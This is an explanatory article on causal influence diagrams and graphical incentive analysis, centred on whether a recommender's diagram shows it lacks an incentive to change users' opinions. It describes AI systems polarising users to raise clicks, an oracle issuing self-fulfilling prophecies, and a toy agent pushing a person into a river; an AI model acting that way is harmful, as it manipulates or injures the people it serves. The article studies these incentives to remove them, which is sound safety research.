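# Reading causal influence diagrams: when one graph admits several causal interpretations

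## What a causal influence diagram is

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes are variables that represent facts about the world, choices that a person or machine makes, and a quantity to maximise. Its arrows represent causal influence, except that an arrow into a choice shows what the decision-maker observes before choosing. Researchers in AI safety use these diagrams to infer which parts of its surroundings a system has an incentive to observe or influence. They assume the system is good at pursuing its objective, and they do not need to inspect its internals.

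This kind of inference from the graph alone is called graphical incentive analysis. It depends on the diagram matching the system, and the same nodes and arrows can describe systems built in different ways. In 2021, researchers used a recommender system's diagram to judge that the system was safe. Others questioned that judgment in 2022 because the diagram did not show how the system had obtained its model of the user.

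### From decision analysis to AI systems

Influence diagrams began as an aid to human decision-makers. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s and describe it as a replacement for decision trees. A decision tree needs a branch for every combination of choices and outcomes, so it grows exponentially with the number of variables, whereas an influence diagram needs only one node per variable. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, wrote that the effect on automated reasoning was mild because the original version lacked formal foundations, for instance for the independencies that a graph encodes. But Boutilier (2005), in *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, called the impact on AI research substantial.

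Not all arrows in the older diagrams were causal. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, from the 1990s, distinguishes information arcs, which point into decisions, from relevance arcs, which point into everything else. A relevance arc is informative mainly when it is missing, because the modeller is then asserting that two variables are independent once certain others are known. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994), Heckerman and Shachter showed that such assertions are not enough to support causal claims, but they also found a special case in which a diagram does reveal causes. If the decision-maker can set each chance variable with an arrow into x to any of its values or leave it alone, and the diagram meets some further conditions, then the variables with arrows into x are causes of x.

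Decision analysts had drawn influence diagrams to help somebody choose well. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind paper, used them to predict what a machine learning system would do if it chose well. It also required every arrow to be causal, whereas the earlier literature had often required this only downstream of decisions. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) then replaced some of the definitions, and a 2021 revision of that work settled the terms that most later writers use. The reason for requiring causal arrows is an argument Miller and others made in 2019, noted by Carey and colleagues, that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions.

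### Graphs, independence and interventions

A directed graph is a set of nodes with arrows between some of them. A directed path is a route that follows the direction of the arrows, and the graph is acyclic if no directed path leads back to its starting point. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its descendants are the nodes further along the directed paths that start from it.

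Everitt and colleagues use a standard example from Pearl. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, which affects whether the security company calls. The graph has arrows from burglar and earthquake to alarm, and from alarm to call. It contains no probabilities, but we can use it to answer some questions about which events are evidence for others.

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, for someone who knows Z, learning Y adds nothing about X: P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z). The test for this on a graph is d-separation. It looks at every route between X and Y, whichever way the arrows point, and at each run of three nodes along the route:

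- In a chain, such as burglar → alarm → call, information passes unless Z contains the middle node. For someone who knows that the alarm rang, news of a burglar says nothing more about the call.
- In a fork, where one variable influences two others, the same rule applies. Knowing the common cause removes the connection.
- In a collider, such as burglar → alarm ← earthquake, the rule turns round. Burglars and earthquakes are unrelated until one hears the alarm. After that, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Learning of the call has the same effect, because the call is a descendant of the alarm. So information passes only if Z contains the middle node or one of its descendants.

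X and Y are d-connected given Z if information can pass between them along at least one path, and d-separated otherwise. If they are d-separated, they are independent given Z whatever probabilities are assigned to the graph. D-connected variables are dependent given Z for at least some assignment of probabilities, though perhaps not the true one.

To say what happens when somebody changes a variable, one needs a structural causal model (SCM). This is a set of functions, one per variable, each giving the variable's value from its parents in the graph and an unmodelled random term. In the version that Carey and colleagues use, the random terms are independent. For example, a room's morning temperature (M) is cold or mild with equal probability, determined by a random term alone. The thermometer reading (T) equals M, except that a random fault flips it one time in ten.

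The operation do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. This differs from observing that X = x. Seeing "cold" on the thermometer should raise someone's probability that the room is cold from 0.5 to 0.9, so P(M = cold | T = cold) = 0.9. If they instead press an ice pack to the sensor until it shows "cold", they learn nothing about the room, so P(M = cold | do(T = cold)) = 0.5.

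All the chance comes from the random terms, so one can hold those terms fixed and ask what a variable would have been under a different intervention. An intervention can also act along a single route. In an example from Carey and colleagues, a lecturer considers putting a lecture online, which affects test results directly and also through attendance. Their model gives the test result that would follow if the lecture stayed offline but attendance dropped to what it would have been online. The definition of control below depends on this quantity.

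### Adding a decision and a utility

A causal influence diagram (CID) sorts the nodes of a causal graph into three types. Chance nodes, drawn as circles or ovals, are ordinary variables. Decision nodes, drawn as rectangles, are choices. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds or octagons, are the numbers whose sum the decision-maker tries to maximize. An arrow into a decision is an information link, usually drawn as a dashed or dotted line. A decision's parents are everything the decision-maker knows when choosing.

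Suppose the room has a heating controller that reads the thermometer (T) and turns the heating on or off (H). The evening temperature (E) depends on the morning temperature (M) and the heating, and comfort (C), the utility, depends on the evening temperature. The heating also affects power use (K), which isn't part of this controller's objective. The arrows are M → T, T → H (an information link), M → E, H → E, E → C and H → K.

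The graph becomes a model once every node except the decision has a function. Carey and colleagues call the result a structural causal influence model. The policy, the rule by which the system chooses its decision from what it observes, supplies the missing function. With a policy in place, the model is an ordinary SCM, and one can compute the expected utility. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected utility.

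Suppose heating makes a cold room comfortable and a mild room too hot, while without heating a cold room stays cold and a mild room stays comfortable. Comfort is 1 for a comfortable evening and 0 otherwise. Always heating and never heating both yield an average comfort of 0.5. The optimal policy is to heat exactly when the thermometer shows "cold", which yields an average of 0.9.

### Three incentives

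Value of information is the oldest of the three concepts. A variable has value of information if observing it raises the highest expected utility the decision-maker can achieve. Without the thermometer, the controller's best expected utility falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the thermometer's value of information is 0.4. The true morning temperature also has value of information, even though the controller cannot observe it, because a direct link from M to H would raise the best expected utility from 0.9 to 1.

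The graphical criterion has two parts. The variable must not be a descendant of the decision, since nobody can observe the result of a choice before making it. And it must be d-connected to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and all the other observations. Everitt and colleagues turn this into a procedure that one can carry out with a pencil:

1. Mark the decision and everything it observes, apart from the variable in question.
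2. Follow the arrows forward from the decision to a utility node.
3. From there, go backwards against the arrows through unmarked nodes. At any unmarked node it is permissible to turn and go forwards.
4. On meeting a marked node while going forwards, turn and go backwards again. On meeting one while going backwards, stop.

The variable can have value of information if some route reaches it. For the thermometer, the route runs from comfort back to the evening temperature, then back to the morning temperature, and then forward to the thermometer.

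An informative observation can still fail this test. In the 2019 paper's example, a system recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. It receives a step count and an estimate of walking distance computed from that count. The estimate is evidence of physical activity, but it adds nothing when the system already has the steps, and every route to it runs through the marked step count.

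If an unobserved variable has value of information, the system will often try to infer it. Everitt and colleagues apply this to university admissions. Suppose two universities can see which department an applicant has chosen but not the applicant's gender. One wants only good students and the right number in each department, while the other covertly wants to shift the gender balance. Gender affects admission through department choice in the same way at both, but only the second university may have a use for knowing an applicant's gender, and therefore a reason to use department choice as a proxy for it.

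A variable has value of information if knowing it would help the decision. It has a response incentive if every optimal policy changes its decision, in at least some circumstances, when the variable is changed. The definition requires this of every optimal policy because a policy can react to something useless and still be optimal. Under the criterion for a response incentive, the variable must be something the system observes or have a directed path to such an observation, that observation must pass the value-of-information test, and the decision must have a directed path to utility. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer. Whether students will fall ill matters to the lecturer's choice but is not known in time, so it has no response incentive, although knowing it in advance would help. The reviews of the lecturer's latest paper are known but irrelevant, so they have no response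 incentive either. The number of graduate students in the class is known and relevant, and it has a response incentive.

The third concept began as the intervention incentive, which the 2019 paper defined as existing whenever the system would gain from being able to set a variable at will. Carey and colleagues objected that this definition covers events no agent could bring about. For example, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. They replaced it with a narrower concept, which the 2021 revision renamed the instrumental control incentive. This is an optimal system's incentive to affect a variable because doing so changes its utility.

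The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the single-route interventions described above. Suppose the variable X took the value it would have had under a different decision d, while everything that does not run through X stayed as it was. There is such an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, this would change expected utility for some d in some situation that can arise under that policy. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer a more intuitive version. The system has two copies of its decision, one that acts only through X and one that acts through everything else, and the incentive exists if the first copy makes any difference to utility.

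When the controller's thermometer shows "cold", the optimal policy heats, and expected comfort is 0.9. If the evening temperature instead took the value it would have had without heating, expected comfort would drop to 0.1, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the evening temperature. The criterion for this incentive is the simplest of the three. It requires a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Power use lies on no such path, so although the controller changes it with every decision, the change is a side effect.

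| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning temperature | yes | yes | no |
| Thermometer | yes | yes | no |
| Evening temperature | not applicable (follows the decision) | no | yes |
| Power use | not applicable (follows the decision) | no | no |

### When a graph admits an incentive

The entries in the table hold for the numbers chosen above. The graph alone supports something weaker. A graph admits an incentive if at least one model compatible with it, that is, one choice of functions and probabilities for its nodes, has that incentive. (Carey and colleagues say that the graph is "compatible with" the incentive.)

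If the thermometer is right only half the time, it is useless, and a policy that ignores it is optimal. The graph is unchanged, though, and still admits value of information for the thermometer. Similarly, if the radiator is disconnected, the evening temperature no longer varies with the heating setting. This model has no instrumental control incentive on the evening temperature, but the graph still admits one.

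If the criterion fails, no choice of numbers produces the incentive, but if it holds, some choice does, though not necessarily the real one. The graph also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, a limitation that *Incentives from a causal perspective* acknowledges for response incentives in particular. Safety arguments from CIDs therefore tend to rest on missing paths.

Suppose a question-answering system earns reward for correct answers, and somebody asks it for next week's price of a share. People who read the answer will trade on it, so the answer affects the price, and the price affects whether the answer was correct. The graph therefore has a directed path from answer to world to reward, and the system may do well by issuing self-fulfilling prophecies. Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy due to Armstrong, the counterfactual oracle, which flips a biased coin for each question.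 On heads, people read the answer but the reward is always zero, so there is no arrow into the reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer, so there is no arrow from the answer to the world, and the system later receives a reward of 1 or −1 depending on whether it was right. Neither graph has a path from the answer through the world to the reward, so neither admits an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world.

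That conclusion follows without data on share prices or the system's ability, but it assumes that variables with no arrow between them have no direct influence on each other in reality. If an engineer looks through the unread answers and trades on them, the second graph is wrong and the argument fails.

### Many numbers, several graphs, several meanings

A diagram can leave things open in three ways, which are easy to confuse. One is that a graph, by design, covers many sets of numbers. The controller's diagram fits both accurate and inaccurate thermometers, and this generality makes a negative result useful. Anyone who needs to know more can measure the thermometer's accuracy.

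A different problem is that one data set can fit several graphs. Suppose that a long record of mornings shows the room and the thermometer agreeing nine times in ten. A graph with an arrow from room to thermometer fits the record perfectly, and so does a graph with the arrow reversed. If we force the thermometer to "cold" with an ice pack, the probability of a cold room stays at 0.5 on the first graph but rises to 0.9 on the second. This experiment will therefore distinguish the two graphs, which no number of further passive records of this kind can do.

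The recommender dispute depends on the remaining possibility, that one graph can have several meanings. Suppose that two buildings install the heating controller and both owners draw the diagram above. In the first building, an engineer wrote the comfort rule before installation. In the second, the comfort score comes from a model that the supplier refits every month to complaints from that building's occupants. For any single evening, an arrow from evening temperature to comfort is correct in both buildings. But in the second building, this month's heating affects this month's complaints, and so next month's scoring rule. People who have been cold for weeks may stop complaining, and cold evenings may then begin to score well. Whether the controller has an incentive to bring this about depends on further facts, such as whether its training rewards scores in later months. The diagram has no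 node for how the model is fitted, so the graphical criteria give the same results for both buildings.

The buildings differ in their data-generating procedure, the process that gives the variables, and any fitted component such as the comfort model, their values. This procedure is part of what we might call a reading of the diagram, a full statement of what its nodes, arrows and interventions stand for in the system it describes. Readings can also differ over, for instance, whether an arrow is causal or merely predictive, or whether the system has a chance to adapt when somebody changes a variable. A larger graph can show some of these differences by adding variables for the rules that connect the ordinary ones. To find out which building one is in, somebody has to ask the supplier where the comfort model comes from, because measuring the temperatures more carefully would not reveal it.

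## One diagram of a recommender system, two conclusions about its safety

The recommender dispute has the same structure as the case of the two buildings, except that here it is people's opinions that drift. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), the revision that settled the terms defined above, considers an algorithm that recommends a series of posts to a user. Its designers want it to get clicks by showing posts that suit the user's interests, not by using polarising posts to make the user click more predictably.

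### The redesign and its diagram

In the first design, the algorithm maximises actual clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, and those opinions affect what the user clicks on, so the diagram has a directed path from posts through influenced opinions to clicks. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions. For example, Everitt and colleagues suggest that if a more emotional user's clicks are easier to predict, a recommender can raise its click rate by adding posts that induce strong emotions.

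Their redesign changes only the objective. A separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts how many clicks the posts will get, and the algorithm maximises that prediction. The new diagram has three chance nodes (the user's original opinions, the user's influenced opinions and a model of the user's opinions), one decision (the posts to show) and one utility (predicted clicks). Six arrows connect them:

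| Arrow | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Original opinions → model of opinions | The model estimates what the user thought at the outset |
| Model of opinions → posts to show (information link) | The system sees the model when it chooses, and cannot see the opinions themselves |
| Original opinions → influenced opinions | What people think later depends on what they thought before |
| Posts to show → influenced opinions | Reading the posts can change the user's mind |
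| Model of opinions → predicted clicks | The prediction is about this particular user |
| Posts to show → predicted clicks | The prediction is about these particular posts |

The redesign removes the arrow from influenced opinions to clicks, leaving no arrows out of influenced opinions. Predicted clicks is now the only node, other than the decision itself, on a directed path from the decision to the utility. The graph therefore admits no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, whatever numbers go into it.

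The other two criteria also give sensible results. A response incentive on the user's original opinions is still possible, because they affect the model and the model is useful for choosing posts. The designers want this incentive, since it lets the system suit its posts to the user. However, the original opinions no longer have value of information. In the first design, the system could gain from knowing them even when it already had the model, because they affect real clicks. In the redesign, they affect the utility only through the model, which the system already observes, so it would gain nothing by learning them.

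Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent trained this way would treat any change in the user's opinions as irrelevant to its performance, but would still deliver content the user wants. Its posts can still influence the user's opinions, because the arrow from posts to influenced opinions remains, but they claim that the agent has nothing to gain from changing them.

### Where the predictor comes from

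In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reproduced the diagram, labelling the nodes H1 and H2 (original and influenced opinions), M (the user model), D (the posts) and U (predicted clicks), and asked how the user model had been obtained. Suppose engineers train it to predict clicks from past user data, which the paper describes as common in practice. If people then started reacting differently to recommended posts, the click data would change. A predictor trained on the new data would make different predictions, and a recommender trained to maximise them would choose different posts. So the system's policy depends on how recommendations change people's minds, even though the diagram has no path from influenced opinions (H2) to the utility (U).

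An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. All users arrive with moderate opinions, and the system shows each of them one post, either neutral or polarising. Users click on the neutral post with probability 0.5, whatever their opinions, and it doesn't change those opinions. The polarising post's headline turns a user extreme with probability s, before the user decides whether to click. Users who stay moderate click with probability 0.3, and those who become extreme click with probability 0.8.

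Suppose engineers fit the predictor to a log of past clicks. The log records that each user was moderate on arrival, which post appeared, and whether the user clicked. For the polarising post, the predictor learns the average over both kinds of reader:

(1 − s) × 0.3 + s × 0.8 = 0.3 + 0.5s

This exceeds the neutral post's 0.5 once s is greater than 0.4. From then on, the system shows the polarising post.

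Suppose the engineers instead build a predictor of what users would click on if their opinions stayed as they were on arrival. It gives the polarising post 0.3 whatever the value of s, so the neutral post always scores higher.

| Chance that the post makes a reader extreme | Prediction fitted to past clicks | Post shown | Prediction with opinion held fixed | Post shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.2 | 0.40 | neutral | 0.30 | neutral |
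| s = 0.6 | 0.60 | polarising | 0.30 | neutral |

Both systems have the diagram above. In each, a model describes the user as moderate, the system receives that description and picks a post, and a fixed function predicts clicks from the description and the post. Yet at s = 0.6, one system makes 60% of its users extreme and the other makes none extreme. The first system can do this without a concept of persuasion. The engineers removed the user's changed opinion from the objective, but the training data already included its effect on clicks.

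At s = 0.2 both systems show the neutral post, so a team couldn't tell them apart by looking only at the chosen posts. They differ in how they would respond to a change in s. Roughly, Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would choose a different policy once its actions had different consequences. They also use this test to decide whether a system's influence on something is goal-directed or incidental. The recommender with the fitted predictor passes if its training counts as part of the system, because it switches posts when s rises from 0.2 to 0.6, but the recommender with the opinion-fixed predictor does not pass.

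They drew a broad conclusion from the case, namely that it casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis and on the papers that had applied it. If one graph supports different conclusions under different interpretations, they wrote, inference from the graph does not seem possible. They also proposed a repair, which is to add a node for the mechanism behind each variable so that the two recommenders get different graphs. (Whether the theorem about control incentives is itself at fault, or only its application to the fitted predictor, is a separate matter.)

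### What the 2021 paper had already said

Everitt and colleagues state a condition in their text that isn't in the diagram. The click predictor must predict whether the original user would click, excluding the effect of opinion changes from reading earlier posts. Kenton and colleagues write that Everitt and colleagues judged the system safe based on the diagram in the earlier paper, and they don't mention this condition. They do say that Everitt and colleagues "likely have in mind a different interpretation", even though Tom Everitt is an author of both papers.

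The 2021 paper does specify a reading under which its conclusion is plausible. The objection to the diagram still holds, because the paper gives that reading in the text beside the diagram, and the graphical criterion takes only the graph as input. Someone who copied the figure into a safety case and fitted the predictor to ordinary logs would get the same reassuring answer from the criterion.

The paper also suggests meeting the condition by training the predictor on how many clicks each post would receive if it was offered individually. This works when the change of opinion comes from earlier posts in a series. If users became extreme over a week of polarising posts, and only then clicked on such posts at a rate of 0.8, offering one post to users who had not been through that week would yield a rate of 0.3. But it doesn't work in the constructed example, where the headline changes the reader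 before the click. Each post in that example is already offered individually, and the logged click rate is still 0.3 + 0.5s. An engineer who follows this suggestion therefore needs to know when opinions change.

Roman Leventov, commenting on the announcement of *Discovering Agents* on the web forum LessWrong, noted that the predicted clicks might instead come from a static formula, such as a fixed click rate adjusted for how strongly the user prefers that kind of content. Nobody would then be refitting the click rule, so a change in how people react to posts would not have to alter it. The user model in Leventov's version is still learned, however. If the engineers keep updating it from clicks that users make after seeing recommendations, it will gradually become a model of their influenced opinions, and the arrow from original opinions to the model will no longer show everything the model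 depends on.

### Removing one route from the objective

Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and colleagues had in mind a procedure from another paper, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). Farquhar and colleagues observe that some parts of the world are both hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by acting on them deliberately. They call these parts delicate. A user's political views are an example, because there may be no acceptable ranking of views from best to worst, and it might be unethical for a designer to impose one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore remove the system's incentive to influence opinions, rather than trying to reward the right ones.

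A path-specific objective gives the system credit for only some of the effects of its action. The designer picks a default action for comparison and decides which arrows in the causal graph should carry the effect of the real action. Each variable then responds to the real action through the chosen arrows, while through the others it responds as if the system had taken the default action.

In the constructed example, let the neutral post be the default. Write C(p, o) for the probability that a user clicks on post p when holding opinion o, and O(p) for the opinion the user would hold after seeing post p. The two objectives are then:

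- ordinary objective: the average of C(p, O(p))
- path-specific objective: the average of C(p, O(neutral))

When s = 0.6, switching from the neutral post to the polarising one raises the click rate under the ordinary objective from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain of 0.1. The path-specific objective holds the user's opinion where the neutral post would have left it, so the same switch lowers the rate from 0.5 to 0.3, a loss of 0.2. The difference of 0.3 comes from the changed opinion (0.5 × 0.6), whose effect the path-specific objective removes.

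The same idea extends to many time steps. Farquhar and colleagues split the state into a delicate part and a robust part. In a recommender, preferences might be delicate, and loyalty, or how often a user comes back, might be robust if we accept that the system may win loyalty by giving good service. The procedure cuts every arrow from the system's present and future actions to later delicate states. It also cuts every arrow from the robust state to later delicate states, because the system could otherwise influence preferences indirectly. They prove that the resulting graph admits no control incentive on the delicate state, and that, apart from a constant, the objective equals the ordinary return computed with the delicate state set to the values it would have had under the default action.

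To use this, a designer needs an estimate of those values. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to get one:

- A policy baseline simulates how opinions would have developed under some other policy that the designer trusts.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how opinions tend to develop by themselves.
- A fixed state assumes that opinions stay as they are.

Whichever the designer picks, the estimate must not depend on the action being evaluated, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. A predictor fitted to ordinary clicks fails this requirement because its estimate for the polarising post reflects opinions that the post itself produced.

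Farquhar and colleagues class the 2021 redesign as a fixed-state method. They say Everitt and colleagues proposed learning a model of a person's preferences, freezing it, and using it to provide the reward. That supports Kenton and colleagues' guess about what the earlier paper meant. But freezing the model isn't enough, because it also has to represent clicks with opinion held fixed. If the engineers in the constructed example fitted a predictor to old clicks and froze it, it could still give 0.60 for the polarising post.

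The designer must also decide when to fix the opinion. In a toy problem from the same paper, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and an ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. If the person's position is fixed at "on the path", the agent calculates that the short path is worth nothing even after a push, so it takes the long path. But if the person has ended up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

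In the constructed example, a recommender that fixes a user's opinion at its current value before each choice will therefore show the polarising post to anyone who has already become extreme, for whatever reason, because such a user clicks on it with probability 0.8. A recommender that fixes opinion at its value on the user's first day won't do this, but it will also ignore every genuine change of mind after that day. Both versions fit the 2021 diagram, which labels the node only "original user opinions".

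### What the designer has to know

Fitting the predictor requires only a log of posts and clicks. For a path-specific objective, the designer must choose variables and draw a causal graph of them, which Farquhar and colleagues admit is difficult in real settings where it is unclear how to divide the world into variables. Someone must also observe the delicate state at least partly, and beliefs are hard to observe. Deciding which parts of the state count as delicate is, they say, an ethical decision.

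Even with a correct graph and a record of opinions, the data may not determine the answer. Suppose that in the constructed example, with s = 0.6, researchers survey users straight after they see the headline. They find that 40% are still moderate and click at a rate of 0.3, while 60% are extreme and click at a rate of 0.8. To compute the path-specific objective, they need to know how often the extreme group would have clicked had they stayed moderate. The example stipulated a rate of 0.3. But the survey and click log would look the same if the people whom the headline persuades were drawn to such posts anyway and would have clicked at a rate of 0.7. The average with opinion held fixed would then be 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54, and the polarising post would score higher.

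The structural causal models described earlier rule this out because their random terms are assumed to be independent, so no hidden trait affects both persuasion and clicking. That assumption may not hold for real users. For a single step, the quantity could in principle be estimated from an experiment that showed people the polarising post while keeping their opinions moderate, but it is hard to see how anyone would run it.

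Over several steps, even ideal experiments are not enough to isolate the effect the designer wants. Suppose that today's post affects how much time a user spends on the platform, and that this time affects tomorrow's clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designer wants to count the direct effect and exclude the effect through opinions. For a single user, this means using the time they spend after today's actual post to work out the direct effect on clicks, and the time they would have spent after the default post to work out their opinions. No experiment can put the same person in both conditions at once. Researchers can measure each condition in a separate group, but they can't tell from the averages how the two outcomes go together in one person.

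Farquhar and colleagues base this on a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. The problem arises when the action affects a variable that affects the outcome both along a route the designer keeps and along one the designer removes. (Farquhar and colleagues state the theorem's condition backwards, writing "no node" where their own example requires one.) In their general diagram, the robust state after the first action is such a variable, so the problem affects nearly every multi-step application.

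The problem has partial solutions. In a simulation, the designer can rerun the same user with the same random draws under both actions and observe both values. Outside a simulation, the designer can make further independence assumptions that experiments cannot confirm, or in some cases compute only bounds. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a poor estimate still removes the incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the action. This seems right, but a recommender that uses a poor estimate may serve its users badly, and its designers will then be tempted to go back to the click log.

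### Changing opinions without an incentive to

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It had ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on what they saw came back more often, and all users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. Neural networks learned to predict what users would click, and every ten steps the training procedure replaced the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best. The path-specific versions computed that score with user preferences held at their initial values, at the values they would have had under random recommendations, or at values from a simple rule of thumb.

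In these 2022 simulations, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, without a meaningful loss of accuracy and with less than 15% added training time. The baseline that used random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. But preferences still drifted under all three, and even when the system recommended articles entirely at random, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift by showing users the same topics more often, whether or not it has any incentive to change their tastes.

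Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad, and they say that their method provides safety only if the state is stable. They hypothesise that political preferences might be stable, since these already withstand pressure from many competing directions. They add that the hypothesis could be wrong, for instance if the content that a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them.

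Suppose we change the constructed example slightly, so that users click on the neutral post with probability 0.25 instead of 0.5. The predictor that holds opinion fixed still gives 0.3 for the polarising post, which is now higher, so the system shows that post to everyone. At s = 0.6, this makes 60% of users extreme. The system would have made the same choice at s = 0, where the post makes no one extreme, so it has no incentive to change anyone's opinions, and the 2021 diagram is correct on this point.

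## Fixing what the arrows mean

In the redesigned recommender's diagram, the arrow from original opinions to the model of opinions could mean several things. It could mean only that knowing one helps predict the other. It could mean that changing people's original opinions would change the models. Or it could mean that a particular user's model would have been different if that user's opinions had been different. These claims need different evidence and support different conclusions about incentives, so anyone interpreting a diagram should first state what an arrow means and what a missing arrow means.

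### A graph and its semantics

Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, distinguishes a graph's syntax, its geometry of nodes and arrows, from its semantics, the interpretation somebody gives to that geometry. The geometry does not determine the interpretation. Dawid warns against reification, the mistake of treating a feature of the drawing as if it had a counterpart in the world. He compares an arrow in a purely probabilistic graph to a construction line on an architect's plan, which helps with the drawing but corresponds to nothing in the house.

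Dawid also warns against shifting from one interpretation to another. An analyst may draw a graph to summarise which variables are independent in a data set, and later treat the same arrows as causes. Dawid thinks defining an arrow as "a direct cause" doesn't help much. To check such a graph against reality, we need an account of direct causes that doesn't refer to the graph, and he finds the usual informal accounts too vague for this.

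### Conditional independence only

On the weakest reading, a graph represents a set of conditional independencies, which one finds by d-separation. Dawid gives four graphs on three nodes:

- A → B → C (a chain)
- A ← B ← C (the reversed chain)
- A ← B → C (a fork)
- A → B ← C (a collider)

The two chains and the fork all represent A and C as independent given B. Dawid calls such graphs Markov equivalent. The collider instead represents A and C as independent when B is unknown. In general, two graphs are Markov equivalent if they join the same pairs of nodes and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents are not joined. Reversing an arrow that isn't part of such a collider changes nothing on this reading, provided the reversal doesn't create one.

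Ordinary influence diagrams use this reading for the arrows into chance nodes, except that the decision-maker sets the decisions. Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) uses a bet to show how little causal content such a diagram may have. Someone bets heads or tails on a fair coin, and the person tossing it does not know the bet. For any given toss, one bet wins and the other loses, so the bet affects the outcome. But the probability of winning is 1/2 either way, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to winning.

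A diagram can also have an arrow where there is no causal influence. In an example from *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, smoking and genotype affect lung cancer, while diet and genotype affect cardiovascular status. Lung cancer is therefore a clue to genotype, and a stronger clue in someone who doesn't smoke. If the modeller leaves out genotype, the diagram needs arrows from both smoking and lung cancer to cardiovascular status to represent the dependencies correctly, although neither affects it.

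Heckerman and Shachter consider ordinary influence diagrams adequate for choosing a decision. The bettor can choose just as well using the diagram without the arrow, because neither bet is better. To represent causes, though, they compare what would happen under different decisions in the same state of the world. They call a variable responsive to the decision if its value would differ in at least one possible state. Whether the bettor wins is responsive to the bet, even though the probability of winning is the same for both bets.

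In the 1990s, these two researchers used the term "causal influence diagram" for something weaker than the diagrams discussed here. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) summarises their main requirement, which is that any variable a decision affects must be a descendant of that decision. This does little to constrain the arrows between other variables, so a reader who finds the term in an older paper shouldn't assume that every arrow in its diagrams is causal.

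### Adding a node for the intervention

Dawid represents interventions by adding what he calls a regime indicator, or regime node. For a variable A, the node F_A is either "idle", meaning that A takes its value in the ordinary way, or equal to some value a, meaning that somebody has set A to a. F_A has no probability distribution, but d-separation applies to it as to any other node. In Dawid's definition, A has a causal effect on B if the distribution of B depends on the value to which somebody sets A.

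Adding F_A to the three equivalent graphs separates one of them from the other two:

| Graph with regime node | What it represents about setting A |
|---|---|
| F_A → A → B → C | B and C may change. Given A = a, their distribution is the same whether somebody set A or it arose by itself |
| F_A → A ← B ← C | Setting A changes neither B nor C |
| F_A → A ← B → C | Setting A changes neither B nor C |

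In the chain, information passes from F_A through A to B. In both the reversed chain and the fork, A is a collider between F_A and B, so information passes only if someone knows A or one of its descendants. These two graphs remain equivalent, which is why Dawid says the arrow from B to C in the fork still does not represent a causal effect. The fork has no regime node for B, so it includes no claim about setting B.

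Putting an ice pack on the thermometer is an intervention of this kind. If the room's temperature determines the reading, the reading is a collider between the room's temperature and the regime node, so chilling the sensor doesn't change the probability that the room is cold.

Richardson and Robins, in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2023), object that a regime node alone can fail to show that observational and experimental results match by coincidence. In their example, people in an observational study who take a dietary supplement have lower cholesterol than those who don't. The manufacturer pays a firm to confirm this in a randomised trial, and the firm alters the measuring software so that the trial's results match the earlier study's.

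Suppose the supplement has no effect on cholesterol. In this invented example, half the population is health-conscious and takes the supplement, and 20% of them have high cholesterol, compared with 40% of everyone else. In a properly randomized trial, 30% of each arm would have high cholesterol, but with the altered software the figures are 20% in the treated arm and 40% in the control arm. The distribution of cholesterol given treatment is then the same in the trial as outside it, which is the condition that F_A → A → B represents, even though the treatment has no effect.

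Richardson and Robins therefore include another variable, the treatment each person would have taken if nobody had intervened. If the software subtracts ten percentage points from both groups in the treated arm, 10% of the health-conscious and 30% of the others will appear to have high cholesterol. Everyone in that arm received the same treatment, so the gap shows that the two kinds of people already differed. In the work they were responding to, Dawid used such a variable but removed it from the final graph, whereas Richardson and Robins keep it and remove the treatment actually applied. In an experiment on a recommender, the equivalent variable is the post that the system would have shown if the experimenters had not overridden it, and engineers can log that post.

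### Interventions on every variable

Judea Pearl's reading extends the claim about interventions to every node. As Dawid describes it, each variable's distribution given its parents must stay the same whether the parents' values arose naturally or were set, and whether or not anyone intervenes on other variables. A graph can represent this with a regime node for every variable. Reversing any arrow would then create or remove a collider, so the graph has no Markov equivalent of the same kind, and every arrow has causal meaning.

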